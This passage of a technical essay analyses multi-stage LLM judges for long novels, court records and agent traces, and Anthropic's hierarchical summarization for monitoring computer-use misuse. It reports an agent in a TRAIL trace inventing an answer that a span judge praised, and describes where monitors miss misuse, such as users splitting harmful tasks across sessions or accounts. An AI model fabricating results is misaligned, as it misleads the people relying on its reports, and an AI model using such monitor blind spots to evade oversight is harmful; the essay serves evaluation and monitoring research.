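Of the four procedures, only the condensed-summary procedure has a final judge that reads shortened text. A model reads the chapters in order and keeps a plot summary of up to 1,000 words and short profiles of the main characters. It also selects passages that show the writing style. The final judge reads only this material. Unlike window notes, the summary is a single running text, and the model is prompted to remove characters who are missing from the current chapter and not crucial to the story.

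The table shows how well the overall scores agreed with readers' ratings.

| Model | One pass (shorter books only) | Averaging | Updating | Condensed summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.5 | 15.2 | 10.9 | 13.4 |
| DeepSeek-v2.5 | 4.8 | 15.1 | 11.6 | 14.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | not reported | 12.3 | 9.3 | 9.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | not reported | 13.8 | 9.9 | 13.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | not reported | 11.6 | 6.7 | 12.4 |
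| Mixtral 8×7B | not reported | 9.0 | 4.2 | 8.3 |

These scores are all very low. GPT-4o's best result, 15.2, means it agreed with readers on fewer than 58% of pairs, and its one-pass result, 5.5, means it agreed on about 53%. The one-pass result also comes from a different sample of books, so the gap between the two scores partly reflects which books the model judged. The books in that sample are shorter, which should make them easier to read in one call, but the sample is also smaller, which makes the score noisier. Yang and Jin add that the one-pass reviews were often generic, even when they told the model to summarize the book first.

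Updating did worse than both averaging and the condensed summary for all six models. The models judged the same books, so the six results are not independent, but together they are more convincing than any one of them. Yang and Jin found that models tended to keep their early opinions. A model that liked the opening chapters barely lowered its assessment when later chapters had problems, and a model that disliked them was just as slow to raise it. Averaging limits this effect because each chapter gets its own score.

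### What the summary keeps

For GPT-4o, the 1.8-point gap between averaging and the condensed summary could easily be chance. The gap was larger for writing and language, where GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of 10.2 with readers' overall ratings under averaging but only 4.5 with the summary. For plot and characters, the summary did about one point better. These differences fit the summary's format, which covers plot and characters at length but includes only a few excerpts of the prose.

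Yang and Jin also tried giving the judge all the chapter summaries instead of the condensed summary. This variant comes closest to the two-stage design, although the model that summarized each chapter also saw a summary of the earlier chapters. GPT-4o's score rose from 13.4 to 14.9 and DeepSeek's from 14.4 to 15.1.

To save money, they used GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-4o to write the condensed summaries. Scores fell by about a quarter, from 13.4 to 10.1 with GPT-4o as the judge and from 14.4 to 10.8 with DeepSeek. They report no significant decline, and chance could explain drops of this size. Still, for each judge, the drop is larger than the one from switching from averaging to a summary.

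Summaries save money because the judge can reuse them. Commercial models' scores varied between runs, so Yang and Jin took the mean of five runs. With GPT-4o, five runs on the test set cost $94 with summaries, $416 with averaging and $499 with updating, since the last two required the judge to reread every book in each run.

A trained judge judged much better from the same kind of summary. Yang and Jin trained NovelCritique, a version of Llama 3.1 8B, on 176,000 reader reviews of the other 450 books. It scored 27.7, or 64% of pairs ranked correctly, while the untrained model scored 12.4. The summaries therefore contained enough information for a better verdict than GPT-4o's, so much of GPT-4o's shortfall came from the final judge. Part of NovelCritique's gain may come from learning how readers rate each genre, because its input included the genre and premise.

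### Judges that overlook weaknesses

Many of the models wrote mostly about a book's strengths and gave good scores to books that readers disliked. Readers gave the novel *Remedial Magic* an average of 2.9 out of 5. Llama 3.1 8B gave its characters 4.0, while NovelCritique gave them 3.0 and described the heroine's development as lacking. When Yang and Jin asked the models for both advantages and disadvantages, the models became too critical.

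Kendall's tau is unaffected by leniency that is the same for every book, because adding ten points to each score leaves the ranking unchanged. A pass-or-fail judge has a fixed threshold, so the same ten points could turn many fails into passes. A designer who tests a judge only by how well it ranks transcripts would miss this leniency.

### Longer novels and newer models

In *ChangJuan*, Yang, Wang and Jin (2026) repeated the comparison on Chinese novels that average 292,000 tokens. The test set had 90 books, and the ratings came from the review site Douban. They split each novel into segments of up to about 8,000 tokens and summarized each segment. The final judge read either all the segment summaries or a condensed version of about 4,000 tokens, along with three excerpts from the book.

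| Basis of the verdict | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-Chat | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segment scores, averaged | 43.7 | 42.8 | 26.2 |
| One summary, updated in sequence | 43.2 | 42.4 | 22.5 |
| All segment summaries | 46.7 | 35.2 | 21.4 |
| Segment summaries, condensed | 45.6 | 42.5 | 24.8 |

GPT-5 did about equally well with all four. DeepSeek-Chat lost seven points when it had to read every segment summary, so a long set of notes can be too much for some final judges. Condensing the notes first may help such a judge, but the extra step can drop facts. With only 90 books, these differences are uncertain too.

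The scores are much higher than on LongStoryEval, but newer models explain little of the rise, since GPT-4o scored 40.1 on the Chinese novels with condensed summaries and 13.4 on the English ones. The books, the readers and the procedure all changed, and any of them could be responsible. Yang and colleagues also told the judge to weigh each aspect according to the book's genre, and without that instruction GPT-5's score fell from 45.6 to 40.3.

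They then gave the judge only the title and premise, to check whether the models already knew the books. GPT-5 still scored 20.9 and DeepSeek-Chat 24.6. A designer of a two-stage judge can run the same test by giving the final judge only the task description. If the verdicts barely get worse without the notes, the notes are contributing little.

Yang and colleagues left one-pass judging for future work, so their results do not show whether a newer model would do better by reading the whole novel.

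### Filling in a checklist from court records

A judge's rating of a novel doesn't show whether the judge got the facts right. In *GAVEL*, Dou, Mamut and Xu (2026) had models fill in a 26-item checklist from the documents of a civil rights lawsuit, a task with facts that can be checked. The items include the filing date, the judge's name, court rulings and settlement terms. One case can have dozens of documents and run to more than 100,000 tokens. For 40 cases, human annotators had filled in the same checklist from summaries written by legal experts, and Dou and colleagues used the annotators' answers as the reference.

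They compared three methods:

- End-to-end reading gives GPT-4.1 all the documents at once and asks about one item at a time.
- Window-by-window reading splits the documents into windows of 16,000 tokens. The model receives each window with the record so far, and keeps the existing values or adds new ones.
- An agent searches the documents for keywords, reads the passages it chooses and updates the checklist. In the best version, a separate agent handled each item.

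The best results for the last two methods came from Qwen3 30B-A3B, a much smaller model than GPT-4.1. The score in the table combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 100. The reference has values for 651 of the 1,040 entries (26 items in 40 cases) and leaves the other 389 empty.

| Method | Score | Filled in, but empty in the reference | Left empty, but filled in the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
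| End-to-end, GPT-4.1 | 46.9 | 107 (28%) | 49 (8%) |
| Searching agent, Qwen3 | 43.5 | 102 (26%) | 39 (6%) |
| Window by window, Qwen3 | 38.8 | 188 (48%) | 15 (2%) |

Reading every window left the fewest gaps. In a separate test on 100 cases, its recall of checklist facts was on average 28 points higher than that of summaries by five leading models. The gain was 37 points for settlements, which are rare and usually come near the end of a record. The comparison favors reading every window, because a summary of 500 to 1,000 words has to leave things out.

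The same method also made the most unsupported entries. Dou and colleagues attribute its low score mainly to wrong values that persisted from window to window. Once a wrong settlement date is in the record, every later call receives it as an established value, and the model's task is to keep or add to those values.

Some of the 188 extra entries may be correct, because the reference comes from expert summaries, not the full documents. For example, the agent recorded a settlement term requiring each side to pay its own legal fees. The evaluation counted this as a hallucination because the reference listed no terms. But such terms are common when parties agree to dismiss a case, and the agent had to quote evidence for each entry, so the summary may have omitted this one.

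The comparison with end-to-end reading involves different models, so it does not show whether one reading is better than many. The agent and the window method used the same model, and the agent scored higher with 59% fewer tokens.

### Independent notes and the work they leave

In a two-stage judge, a wrong date in the note on window 3 cannot influence the judge of window 4, because that judge never sees the note. The error stays in that note, and the final judge can compare it with the others. But independent window judges don't necessarily make fewer errors, and they may make more because they lack the earlier context. The final judge still has to remove the errors and combine what is left.

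The final judge also has to combine notes that are each correct. One of the cases concerned Idaho's abortion law. A district court ordered the state not to enforce the law in certain medical emergencies. An appeals court suspended the order in September 2023 and lifted the suspension in October. The Supreme Court suspended it again from January to June 2024, and the order ended in March 2025, when the parties agreed to dismiss the case. A window judge could correctly report that the order was in force, suspended or dissolved, depending on which window it read. The final judge therefore needs the date of each report, as with the approvals in the office run.

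Comparing entries can also expose errors that don't show up in any single answer. Some courts appoint a monitor to report on whether a defendant obeys an order. The window method named a monitor in only 2 of the 40 cases, but it filled in findings from a monitor's reports in 31. End-to-end reading named a monitor in 3 cases and filled in findings in 24, so splitting the record was not the only cause. Both methods filled in each item separately, and neither checked the answers against each other. A final judge that saw the whole checklist could question at least 29 of the window method's entries from this mismatch alone.

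The window method's errors may be easier for a final judge to correct, because it can check an extra entry against its quotation but cannot supply a missing one. Dou and colleagues' prompt required these quotations. However, asking about each item separately takes many calls. A case of 512,000 tokens has 32 windows of this size, so 26 items would take 832 calls before the final judge starts.

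## Agent traces on the TRAIL benchmark: judging each step and judging the whole

The log of an agent's run already comes in pieces, so a program doesn't have to cut it into windows as it would a novel or a court file. Logging software records the run as a trace, a tree of spans. Each span is one unit of work, such as a call to the model or to a tool, and a designer can give every span its own judge.

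*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) provides 148 traces for testing such judges. The traces contain 1,987 spans, in which annotators marked 841 errors. In 117 traces, a manager agent and a search agent answer research questions from the GAIA benchmark. In the other 31, a single agent fixes software bugs from SWE-bench. For each error, the annotators recorded the span, the kind of error, the evidence and the impact. They also rated each trace as a whole from 1 to 5.

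Many of the errors are small. Formatting errors and failures to follow an instruction make up 353 of the 841 errors, and about 44% of these had a low impact. Deshpande and colleagues provoked some errors by giving the coding agent extra constraints, such as limits on output length.

The traces average about 287,000 tokens for GAIA and 617,000 for SWE-bench, but much of that length can be repetition. The log of a model call includes the messages the model received, so early messages appear again in every later call. If each of 20 calls adds 2,000 tokens to a conversation, the conversation is 40,000 tokens long, but a log that repeats it at every call is 420,000 tokens long. Removing the repeats would let a single-pass judge read many traces that now seem too long.

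The repetition also makes a span judge different from a window judge. *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for testing judges of agents, defines a span as a call that receives the earlier conversation as its input. A judge that reads the whole span of a model call can therefore see much of what came before the call, but nothing that came after. If the judge reads only a tool's arguments and output, it sees nothing from before or after the tool call.

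### Span judgments and trace-level judgments

In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) describe a framework that judges both the individual spans of a trace and the trace as a whole. They work for Deepchecks, which sells evaluation tools, so they have a commercial interest in the result.

At the bottom of the tree, a judge scores each model call from 1 to 5 on whether it followed instructions and whether its reasoning was sound. The judge scores each tool call on whether it did what it was meant to do. The judge gives a short rationale for every score, and a score below a set threshold fails the span. Other checks detect error messages, refusals to answer and slow responses.

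A fixed rule then passes the failures upward. If $\mathrm{Ch}(s)$ is the set of spans directly below span $s$, the default rule is

$$v(s) = \begin{cases} \text{fail} & \text{if any span in } \mathrm{Ch}(s) \text{ fails} \\ \text{pass} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

When this rule applies at every level, a single failed span at the bottom makes the whole trace fail, so false alarms add up as they do over many windows. Users can instead choose a rule that fails a span only if more than a set share of its children fail, one that fails it only if all of them fail, or one that ignores certain kinds of span.

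Trace-level judges consider all the spans below an agent together. They score how well the agent kept to its plan, whether its tool calls covered the goal, whether it wasted calls, and whether its final answer was complete. Madvil and colleagues do not say how much of each span these judges receive. They face the same length problem as a single-pass judge if they read every span in full, and can miss the same kinds of facts as a final judge if they read only extracts.

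### What the results measure

Madvil and colleagues compared their framework with judges that read the whole trace in one call. They also included the published results of *AgentCompass* (Kartik, Sapra and colleagues, 2025), which comes from another vendor, FutureAGI. AgentCompass searches the whole trace for errors, then groups them, scores the trace and writes a summary.

| Judge | GAIA, location | GAIA, kind of error (F1) | SWE-bench, location | SWE-bench, kind of error (F1) |
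|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework, GPT-5.4 | 0.823 | 0.547 | 0.860 | 0.698 |
| Single pass, GPT-5.4 | 0.292 | 0.434 | 0.070 | 0.504 |
| Single pass, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.336 | 0.352 | 0.000 | 0.410 |
| Single pass, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.259 | 0.238 | 0.072 | 0.330 |
| Single pass, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.546 | 0.389 | 0.238 | 0.148 |
| AgentCompass | 0.657 | 0.309 | 0.250 | 0.232 |

The first two rows use the same model, so the difference between them comes from the method. In a single pass, GPT-5.4 could not read 6% of the GAIA traces and 22.6% of the SWE-bench traces because they exceeded its context window. The comparison excludes those traces from the single-pass score, so the gap comes from the model's poor performance on the traces it could read.

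The location score is the share of predicted error spans that the annotators also marked, so missed errors do not lower it. If a trace has ten error spans, a judge that flags one of them and nothing else scores 1.0, while a judge that flags twelve spans and finds nine of the ten scores 0.75. The framework's 0.860 therefore means that its flags were usually in the right place, but it does not measure how many errors the framework missed.

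Overlooked errors alone cannot explain such low single-pass location scores. Deshpande and colleagues found errors in 192 of the 1,010 spans in the SWE-bench traces, so a judge that picked spans at random would be right about 19% of the time. GPT-5.4 was right 7% of the time. The published span counts are not entirely consistent, but a score this far below chance suggests that the judge has trouble reporting which span contains the error. In TRAIL, the judge must report each location by copying a 16-character identifier from a log of several hundred thousand tokens. A single-pass judge can describe an error correctly and attach the wrong identifier. In the framework, the program already has a record of which span each judge read, so the judge does not need to copy an identifier.

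*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports a similar pattern with an older model. GPT-4o read the name, status and attributes of each step in 143 TRAIL traces and never picked the exact step of the annotated error. Always guessing the middle of the trace was right for 10% of the GAIA traces and 3% of the SWE-bench ones. A designer could avoid the problem by asking a single-pass judge to quote the faulty text and having a program look up the span that contains it.

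The F1 scores for kinds of error support this reading. F1 falls when a judge misses errors, and the framework beat the single pass by only 26% on GAIA and 38% on SWE-bench. The single-pass judge recognized many of the errors it could not locate. A developer fixing an agent needs to know where an error occurred, but a final verdict depends more on what went wrong.

### Splitting the text or splitting the question

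Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, directly measured how many errors their judges missed. They divided the criteria among seven judges instead of dividing the trace. For example, one judge checks whether the agent followed its plan, and another checks whether it called its tools correctly. A program removed repeated messages from the traces before the judges read them. On 59 GAIA traces with 281 annotated errors, the seven judges together found 267 errors and located 241 in the trace. The best single judge found 154 and located 138.

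This count has the opposite weakness, because it does not penalize false alarms and seven judges have more chances to raise them. Jia and colleagues also wrote the prompts with examples from the other half of the GAIA traces. Even so, their result offers another explanation for the framework's success. Madvil and colleagues gave each judge both less text and a narrower question, and they did not test the two changes separately. They conclude that the method, not the model, is the bottleneck. The comparison with GPT-5.4 supports that conclusion for locating errors, but it does not show that the improvement came from reading less text.

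The comparison also doesn't test the overall verdict. All of the reported measures concern individual errors, although TRAIL includes human ratings of whole traces that could have been compared with the framework's verdicts. A system that is good at finding errors isn't necessarily good at rating a whole run. On the GAIA traces, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's overall scores correlated at 0.74 with the annotators' ratings, but only 20% of its error locations were right. About 66% of AgentCompass's locations were right, but its overall scores correlated at 0.43. Kartik and colleagues attribute the lower correlation to valid errors that their system found and the annotators missed.

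### Doubts about the annotations

Madvil and colleagues found several problems with the labels. In one trace, the agent repeatedly called a scrolling tool with malformed arguments. The annotators attributed the error to the tool span in some steps and to the model call in others, although the cause was the same each time. In another trace, an agent skipped a search it had planned and made up an answer. The annotators gave the span two labels for this, one for deviating from the goal and one for not following instructions.

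A third label was wrong. The annotator wrote that an agent had wasted resources by repeating a search with an empty query. The log shows two searches with different queries. The first found nothing, the tool returned a suggestion to use a less specific query, and the second search succeeded.

Reviewers checked a sample of the annotated traces and changed the labels on 5% to 6% of the spans, which Deshpande and colleagues take as a sign of high agreement. But a reviewer who sees the first annotator's label may accept it too readily, so this is weaker evidence than two independent sets of labels would be.

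Labeling mistakes can lower or raise a judge's location score. A judge loses credit for flagging a real error that the annotators missed, and Kartik and colleagues report that many of their apparent false alarms were such errors. A judge can also gain credit by flagging a span that should not have been labeled. Conflicts over whether to label a tool span or a model call may be uncommon, because any judge would struggle to reach 0.86 if that choice were often arbitrary.

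### The video-lookup trace

Madvil and colleagues use one GAIA trace to argue that both kinds of judgment are necessary. The question asks for the airflow of two devices, Cheater and Cheater Beater, as measured in a YouTube video. The manager agent sends the search agent to look for the figures. The search agent reads web pages, fails several times to scroll down, and reports that it could not find the figures. The manager answers "1325, 1250" anyway. The table summarizes the main span notes, with scores out of 5.

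| Span | Score | The span judge's rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Search agent, step 6, tool call | 1 | The scroll failed with an error. |
| Search agent, step 7, model call | 3 | The agent called the scrolling tool with the wrong arguments. |
| Search agent, step 7, tool call | 1 | The scroll failed with an error. |
| Search agent, step 8, model call | 2 | The last scroll call was correct, though earlier ones were not. |
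| Search agent, step 8, tool call | 1 | The scroll failed with an error. |
| Search agent, step 9, model call | 3 | The agent searched thoroughly, did not find the figures, and asked for clarification. |
| Manager, step 2, model call | 2 | The agent found no authoritative figures but "responsibly provided approximate values" from community recollections. |
| Manager, final answer | 2 | The answer follows the required format and correctly gives the two figures. |

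The trace-level judge wrote that the agent had reported the figures "without any supporting evidence from tool outputs" and called the answer fabricated. It gave scores of 2 for keeping to the plan and 1 for tool coverage.

Annotators had marked four problems in this trace. The agent searched badly, wasted calls, made formatting errors in its tool calls and invented the answer. According to Madvil and colleagues, the span judgments caught only the formatting errors and the invention, and the trace-level judgments caught everything except the formatting errors. But the evidence that the span judgments caught the invention is mixed. The summary table quotes a span judge as writing that the agent "invents CFM values without verification" (CFM is cubic feet per minute), but that sentence does not appear in the full trace in the appendix. The two notes there on the manager's answer have low scores,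 but their rationales praise the answer.

A final judge that reads only the span rationales would learn that the agent searched thoroughly, had trouble with one tool, and gave approximate figures in the right format. It would probably pass the run, perhaps with a remark about the failed scrolls. A more careful judge could notice that the search agent found no figures and ask where the manager got them. "Community recollections" sounds like an answer, but the judge cannot tell from the rationales whether the phrase refers to a web page the agent read or something the manager made up.

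The scores don't resolve this either. A judge that saw them would know something was wrong with the final answer, but the rationale next to the score gives no reason to mark the answer down, so the judge would have to trust either the score or the rationale.

With both kinds of note, the final judge can tell that the agent invented the "approximate values" it was praised for, and so fails the run. The judge learns from the trace-level note that the values have no source in the tool outputs, and from the note on step 9 that the search found nothing.

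| Problem | Final judge with span notes alone | Final judge with both kinds of note |
|---|---|---|
| Poor search | Missed, because the notes call the search thorough | Found |
| Wasted calls | Can be inferred from three failed scrolls | Found |
| Formatting errors in tool calls | Found | Found |
| Invented answer | Suspected at most | Found, if the judge believes the trace-level note |

No span judge reported wasted calls, but a final judge can count the three failed scrolls across their notes. It cannot detect the poor search from those notes, because none of them includes the queries or the reason the pages were irrelevant.

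The last cell in the table depends on which note the final judge trusts. One note calls the figures fabricated, another calls them correct, and the notes alone cannot prove which is right. The final judge should prefer the trace-level note because the judge that wrote it saw more of the trace, not because its wording is stronger. That note could still be wrong, because "No tool output supports this" is a claim about every output in the trace, and a judge that missed one page could make it by mistake.

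### Why any single failure is too strict

The any-failure rule correctly fails the video-lookup trace, since many of its spans have low scores. But annotators found at least one error in 144 of the 148 TRAIL traces, so even with perfect span judges the rule would pass only four.

Madvil and colleagues give an example in which the any-failure rule is clearly unfair. Annotators gave one agent's run a perfect overall rating of 5, although in one of its eleven spans the agent left out a tag meant to mark the end of its plan. The annotators and the span judge both noticed the missing tag, and nothing else went wrong. The rule treats this run the same as one with an invented answer. Madvil and colleagues counted 44 traces rated at least 3.5 overall in which annotators had marked some error.

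The framework's other rules don't separate the two cases either, because they also depend only on the number and type of failed spans. One failure in eleven spans is 9%, so a rule that allows 10% of spans to fail would pass the run with the missing tag. It would also pass a run of 20 spans in which the only flagged span is a fabricated final answer. A rule that ignores failed tool calls doesn't help, since both errors occurred in model calls. A rule that fails a run only when every span fails would pass both.

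For this reason, Madvil and colleagues call for better aggregation. They suggest weighting errors by severity, ignoring those that did not affect the outcome, and using the judges' rationales. In principle, a final judge that reads the rationales could do all of this. It could distinguish a span that lacks a tag from one that contains an invented figure, treat three failed scrolls with the same cause as one problem, and identify errors that a later step repaired.

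Rationales also let a final judge discount an overstated label. In a SWE-bench trace, an agent printed 1,000 characters of a file when its instructions allowed 500. The annotators marked this as a failure to follow an instruction. AgentCompass classified it as a safety risk involving data exposure, and Kartik and colleagues argue that this is the better diagnosis. A final judge that received only the label could conclude that the agent had leaked private data, but the evidence would show that the agent had printed too much of a file, and the judge could then consider whether anything in the file was sensitive.

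But the video-lookup trace shows the risk of relying on the span judges' words. The simple rule correctly fails that run, while the span judges' praise could persuade a final judge to pass it. A program can catch some of these cases by looking for notes that give a low score without stating a fault, and asking the span judge to explain the score or change it. Scores alone may be of little use. In Mohammadi's simulated support desk, the smaller of the two models that checked every step reported the same confidence, 0.90, in 89% of cases.

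A designer could use TRAIL's overall ratings to test whether a final judge improves on the rule, by giving both the same span notes and comparing their verdicts with the human ratings. The 44 well-rated traces with errors would show whether the final judge can rate a trace well despite a small mistake, and badly rated traces would show whether it is too lenient. Madvil and colleagues leave such aggregation to future work.

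### Letting the final judge return to the trace

If a note looks doubtful, the final judge could check the original span. *AutoJudge* (ICML 2026) describes a system that combines this kind of lookup with two-stage judging. The user supplies a trace, a list of error types and an output format. A model called the MetaAgent then designs a set of intermediate judges and a final judge that combines their results. For long traces, the system can work from a summary and look up individual steps of the original through controlled access. *AutoJudge* attributes better efficiency and robustness to separating the building of the judges from running them.

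According to its abstract, AutoJudge equals or beats earlier systems with fixed judges on several benchmarks, and performs well with both full and summarized traces. The abstract gives no figures for that comparison. "Strong performance" on summaries could mean that the summaries lose almost nothing, or that looking up the original steps makes up for what they lose. A designer would need separate results with and without the lookups to know which is true.

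The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* would count a final judge with this ability as an agent, because it collects evidence before it decides. If $J$ is the set of spans that the judge opens, its verdict becomes

$$v = g(m_1, \dots, m_n, x_J, Q)$$

where $x_J$ is the original text of those spans. The judge could settle the conflict in the video-lookup trace cheaply. A program searches all the tool outputs for "1325" and "1250". If it finds them, the judge reads the surrounding text to see whether they refer to the right devices. If it finds neither, the judge has good evidence that the agent made them up, although a page might have written "1,325" or shown the figures in an image.

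*OmniStepBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents, uses a second judge in this way. The second judge reads the first judge's rationale, the task, the agent's full run and the files the agent produced, and resets the score to zero if the evidence does not support it. This review found 143 unsupported scores, many of them given because the first judge mistook convincing text for completed work, much as the span judge accepted the "approximate values". The second judge reviews only positive scores that meet certain fixed conditions, so it cannot correct the score of a run that the first judge wrongly failed.

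Other systems give the judge wider access. In *WeaveBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, the judge can open the finished files, view images and go back through the agent's steps. *Verifying the Verifiers* tested judges that decide whether a failed run was the agent's fault or came from a defect in the task. Some judges had only the text, some could read files, and some could run code. The best of nine combinations of model and access was GPT-5.2 Codex running code. Its agreement with human annotators was 0.83, compared with 0.93 among the humans, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A judge that runs code can establish facts that are not in the transcript, which neither a window judge nor a single-pass judge can do.

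Even with access to the original text, the judge may defer to a confident span note, as strong judges deferred to false expert reviews. Asking it to quote the text behind its verdict would at least let a reviewer see when this happens.

The notes still determine where the judge looks first. In the office run, if all six notes read "no violation", the judge has no reason to open anything. If a note records that the agent emailed client B, the judge can search for that name and find the late approval in window 6. But the rule in window 1 does not mention client B, so the judge also has to know to look for the user's instructions. A program can ensure the judge sees them by always including the user's messages with the notes.

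## Anthropic's summaries of computer-use activity

Anthropic monitors some uses of its models with a two-stage system in which people, not a model, go back to the original text. It built the system for computer use, a feature launched in October 2024 that lets its model Claude operate a computer. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, described the design in February 2025. The system judges one user's activity across many interactions, whereas the agent judges described so far assess a single run.

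### From interactions to a report on one user

An interaction (a prompt and the model's completion) can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images. In the first stage, a model condenses each interaction into a structured summary of a few hundred tokens. The summary covers the user's intent, any real-world outcomes, and details such as the languages used. Anthropic keeps the exact summarization prompt secret to make the summarizer harder to attack.

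In the second stage, a model reads hundreds of these summaries, usually all from one user, and writes a report. The report breaks the activity down by type, analyzes possible harms and cites representative interactions. The prompt defines several tiers of harm, with examples of each, and the model assigns one. Anthropic uses the tiers to decide which reports its staff should read. If staff confirm a violation, the company can warn or ban the user.

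Suppose a user has 200 interactions of 100,000 tokens each. Together they contain 20 million tokens, about 20 times what a million-token context window can hold. If each summary is 300 tokens, the second-stage model reads only 60,000 tokens.

### Why one score per interaction is not enough

A user who asks Claude to click a button on a website may be testing the site. The same request may come from a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. A judge that reads only the request can't tell which of the two sent it.

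Monitoring systems usually use models called classifiers to score each interaction for particular kinds of harm, then combine the scores into a measure such as the share of a user's interactions that break the rules. Suppose two users have 200 interactions each. A tester has Claude repeatedly click the checkout button of one unfinished online shop, while a click-farm operator has it click one advertisement on each of 200 sites. If the classifier gives every interaction a score of 0.02, both users have the same average and no violations. No method that uses only the scores can distinguish them, and a threshold low enough to flag one would flag both.

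A model that reads the summaries can notice the 200 advertisements on 200 sites, because the evidence is in the total, as with the payments in the office run. But this works only if the summaries record which site Claude visited and what it clicked. The operator can claim to be testing a website, so the summary might give the intent as "test a button" and the outcome as "clicked the button". The tester's summaries could look the same, and the second-stage model could then tell the two apart no better than it could from the scores.

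Sumers and colleagues had another reason to prefer summaries. Developers train classifiers to find specific harms, so unexpected ones are hard to detect. There is far too much unflagged traffic for people to read, and having them read it would raise privacy concerns. The summarizer also receives a list of harms, but it is instructed to flag overtly harmful use that is not on the list as well. It flagged attempts to buy precursors and components for explosives, which the list did not cover. This one success doesn't show how many other unlisted harms the summarizer missed.

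Anthropic runs the summaries alongside classifiers, which need less computation. The harm tier is a coarse score, but a reviewer who doubts it can read the report and the interactions it cites.

### Whole interactions instead of windows

Cutting a transcript into windows can put a rule in one window and its breach in another. A first-stage judge that reads a whole interaction usually sees both the user's instructions and what the model did with them. The facts that no single first-stage judge can see are then mostly patterns across many interactions.

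Computer use complicates this because each call to the model repeats the earlier history, as in the TRAIL traces. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 95% of the tokens in its tests were input for this reason. If a monitoring system treats each call as an interaction, the summary of a late call covers most of the run. But a run of 20 calls then produces 20 overlapping summaries, and the second-stage model could count one purchase many times. Sumers and colleagues don't say how their system handles this. Labeling each summary with the run it belongs to would help.

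Users can also split a harmful task on purpose, for example by researching a target in one session and writing a threatening message in another. A report on the user can connect the two sessions, unless the user used a different account for each.

Anthropic's Clio system groups similar conversations from different accounts (*Clio*, 2024). It converts a feature of each conversation, such as its topic, into a list of numbers, groups conversations whose numbers are close, and arranges the groups in a hierarchy from broad categories to narrow ones. If 50 accounts each click four advertisements, each per-user report may look harmless, but Clio could show a group of 200 similar conversations. The per-user report works better for the user who researches a target in one conversation and then writes a threat in another, because Clio would probably put the two conversations in different groups.

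### What 96% accuracy means for a report

Members of Anthropic's Safeguards team compared summaries with the original interactions, some from real users and some from colleagues deliberately testing the system. They rated each summary for accuracy (it contained nothing invented) and completeness (it captured everything important). The possible ratings were "Yes", "Mostly", which allowed only minor flaws, "Partially" and "No". For summaries by Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new), 96% were at least "Mostly" accurate, which the team considered good enough for judging harm, and 98% were at least "Mostly" complete.

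At these rates, a report built on 200 summaries rests on an average of

$$200 \times 0.04 = 8$$

summaries that are not accurate enough, and four that are not complete enough. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 200 are accurate enough is $0.96^{200}$, or about 0.03%.

If eight of 200 summaries of a click farm's activity are wrong, the other 192 still show the pattern. Errors matter much more when a case depends on a single interaction. One bad summary can omit the purchase of an explosive component. It can also describe a purchase that never happened, and the second-stage model may then base its report on it.

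The average completeness rating is a very poor measure of whether summaries keep such details. Suppose one interaction in 500 contains a detail that would decide a case, and the summarizer omits it every time. If all the other summaries are complete, the rating is still 99.8%. A summarizer rated 98% could therefore lose every decisive detail. Salle and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in the coding sessions they studied, where summaries retained most information but lost many of the instructions about what to leave alone. To measure the risk, a designer would need to take interactions with known rare details and count how many of those details survive.

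The raters also compared each summary only with its own interaction. "Clicked a button on a web page" may be a complete account of an uneventful session, and a rater has no reason to object that it omits the site's address, because the address matters only when the summary is read alongside 199 others.

### Checking the report against the interactions

Reports on a user's overall activity are harder to rate because they contain more inference. For the launch of computer use, reviewers checked them as part of their work. A reviewer read the report first and, if it seemed to describe a violation, then read the interactions it cited and a random sample of the user's other prompts.

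The reviewer can use the citations to catch unsupported claims. For example, the mistake would be obvious if the report accused a user of posting fake reviews but cited an interaction in which the user filled in a form on a test site. But the model that wrote the report also chose the citations, so checking them can't reveal what it left out or what the summaries had already lost. The reviewer can find such omissions only through the random sample, and the chance of finding them depends on how common the missing material is. The table assumes a sample of 10 drawn from all 200 interactions, since Sumers and colleagues don't give their sample size.

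| Fault in the report | Cited interactions | Chance that the sample includes relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Describes an act that the cited interaction does not contain | Exposed | Not needed |
| Omits a permission that the user mentioned in one other interaction | Not exposed | 5% |
| Omits ten harmful interactions | Not exposed | 41% |
| Omits an activity that makes up half of all interactions | Not exposed | Over 99.9% |

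A larger gap in the procedure is that it could not catch misuse whose omission made the report look harmless, because reviewers sampled the interactions only when the report already looked bad. In those cases, the sample could reveal an omitted excuse or further misuse by a suspect.

Sumers and colleagues calculated precision (the share of flagged users whom reviewers confirmed as harmful) and recall against these human judgments, and revised the prompt to improve both. They published neither figure. Even a published recall could be too high. Suppose 100 users do something harmful, and the reports on 40 of them leave it out. The system flags the other 60, and reviewers confirm them but clear the 40 after reading only their reports. Measured recall is then 100%, although the system caught only 60% of the harmful users.

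To find the missing 40, reviewers would have to read original interactions from users whose reports look clean, which is the kind of reading Anthropic wanted to avoid for privacy reasons. They would also have to check many users. If one clean report in 1,000 misses misuse, a random sample of 100 users with clean reports has less than a 10% chance of including even one case.

Sumers and colleagues write that the reports proved highly reliable in practice. However, apart from the activity of known testers, the most harmful behavior they had seen was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. Spam is repetitive, so a report can easily be right about it even if a few of the summaries are bad. Experience with spam is therefore weak evidence of how reliable the reports would be for a serious act that appears in only one interaction.

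### An outside comparison

Anthropic did not publish a comparison with other designs, but Tian and colleagues made a small one. They gave agents 52 malicious computer tasks, such as disabling a firewall or stealing credentials, and had language models monitor the agents. The ordinary monitor judged each step and labeled the whole task malicious if it flagged any step. The alternative followed Anthropic's method of summarizing the interactions first and then judging a report on all of them.

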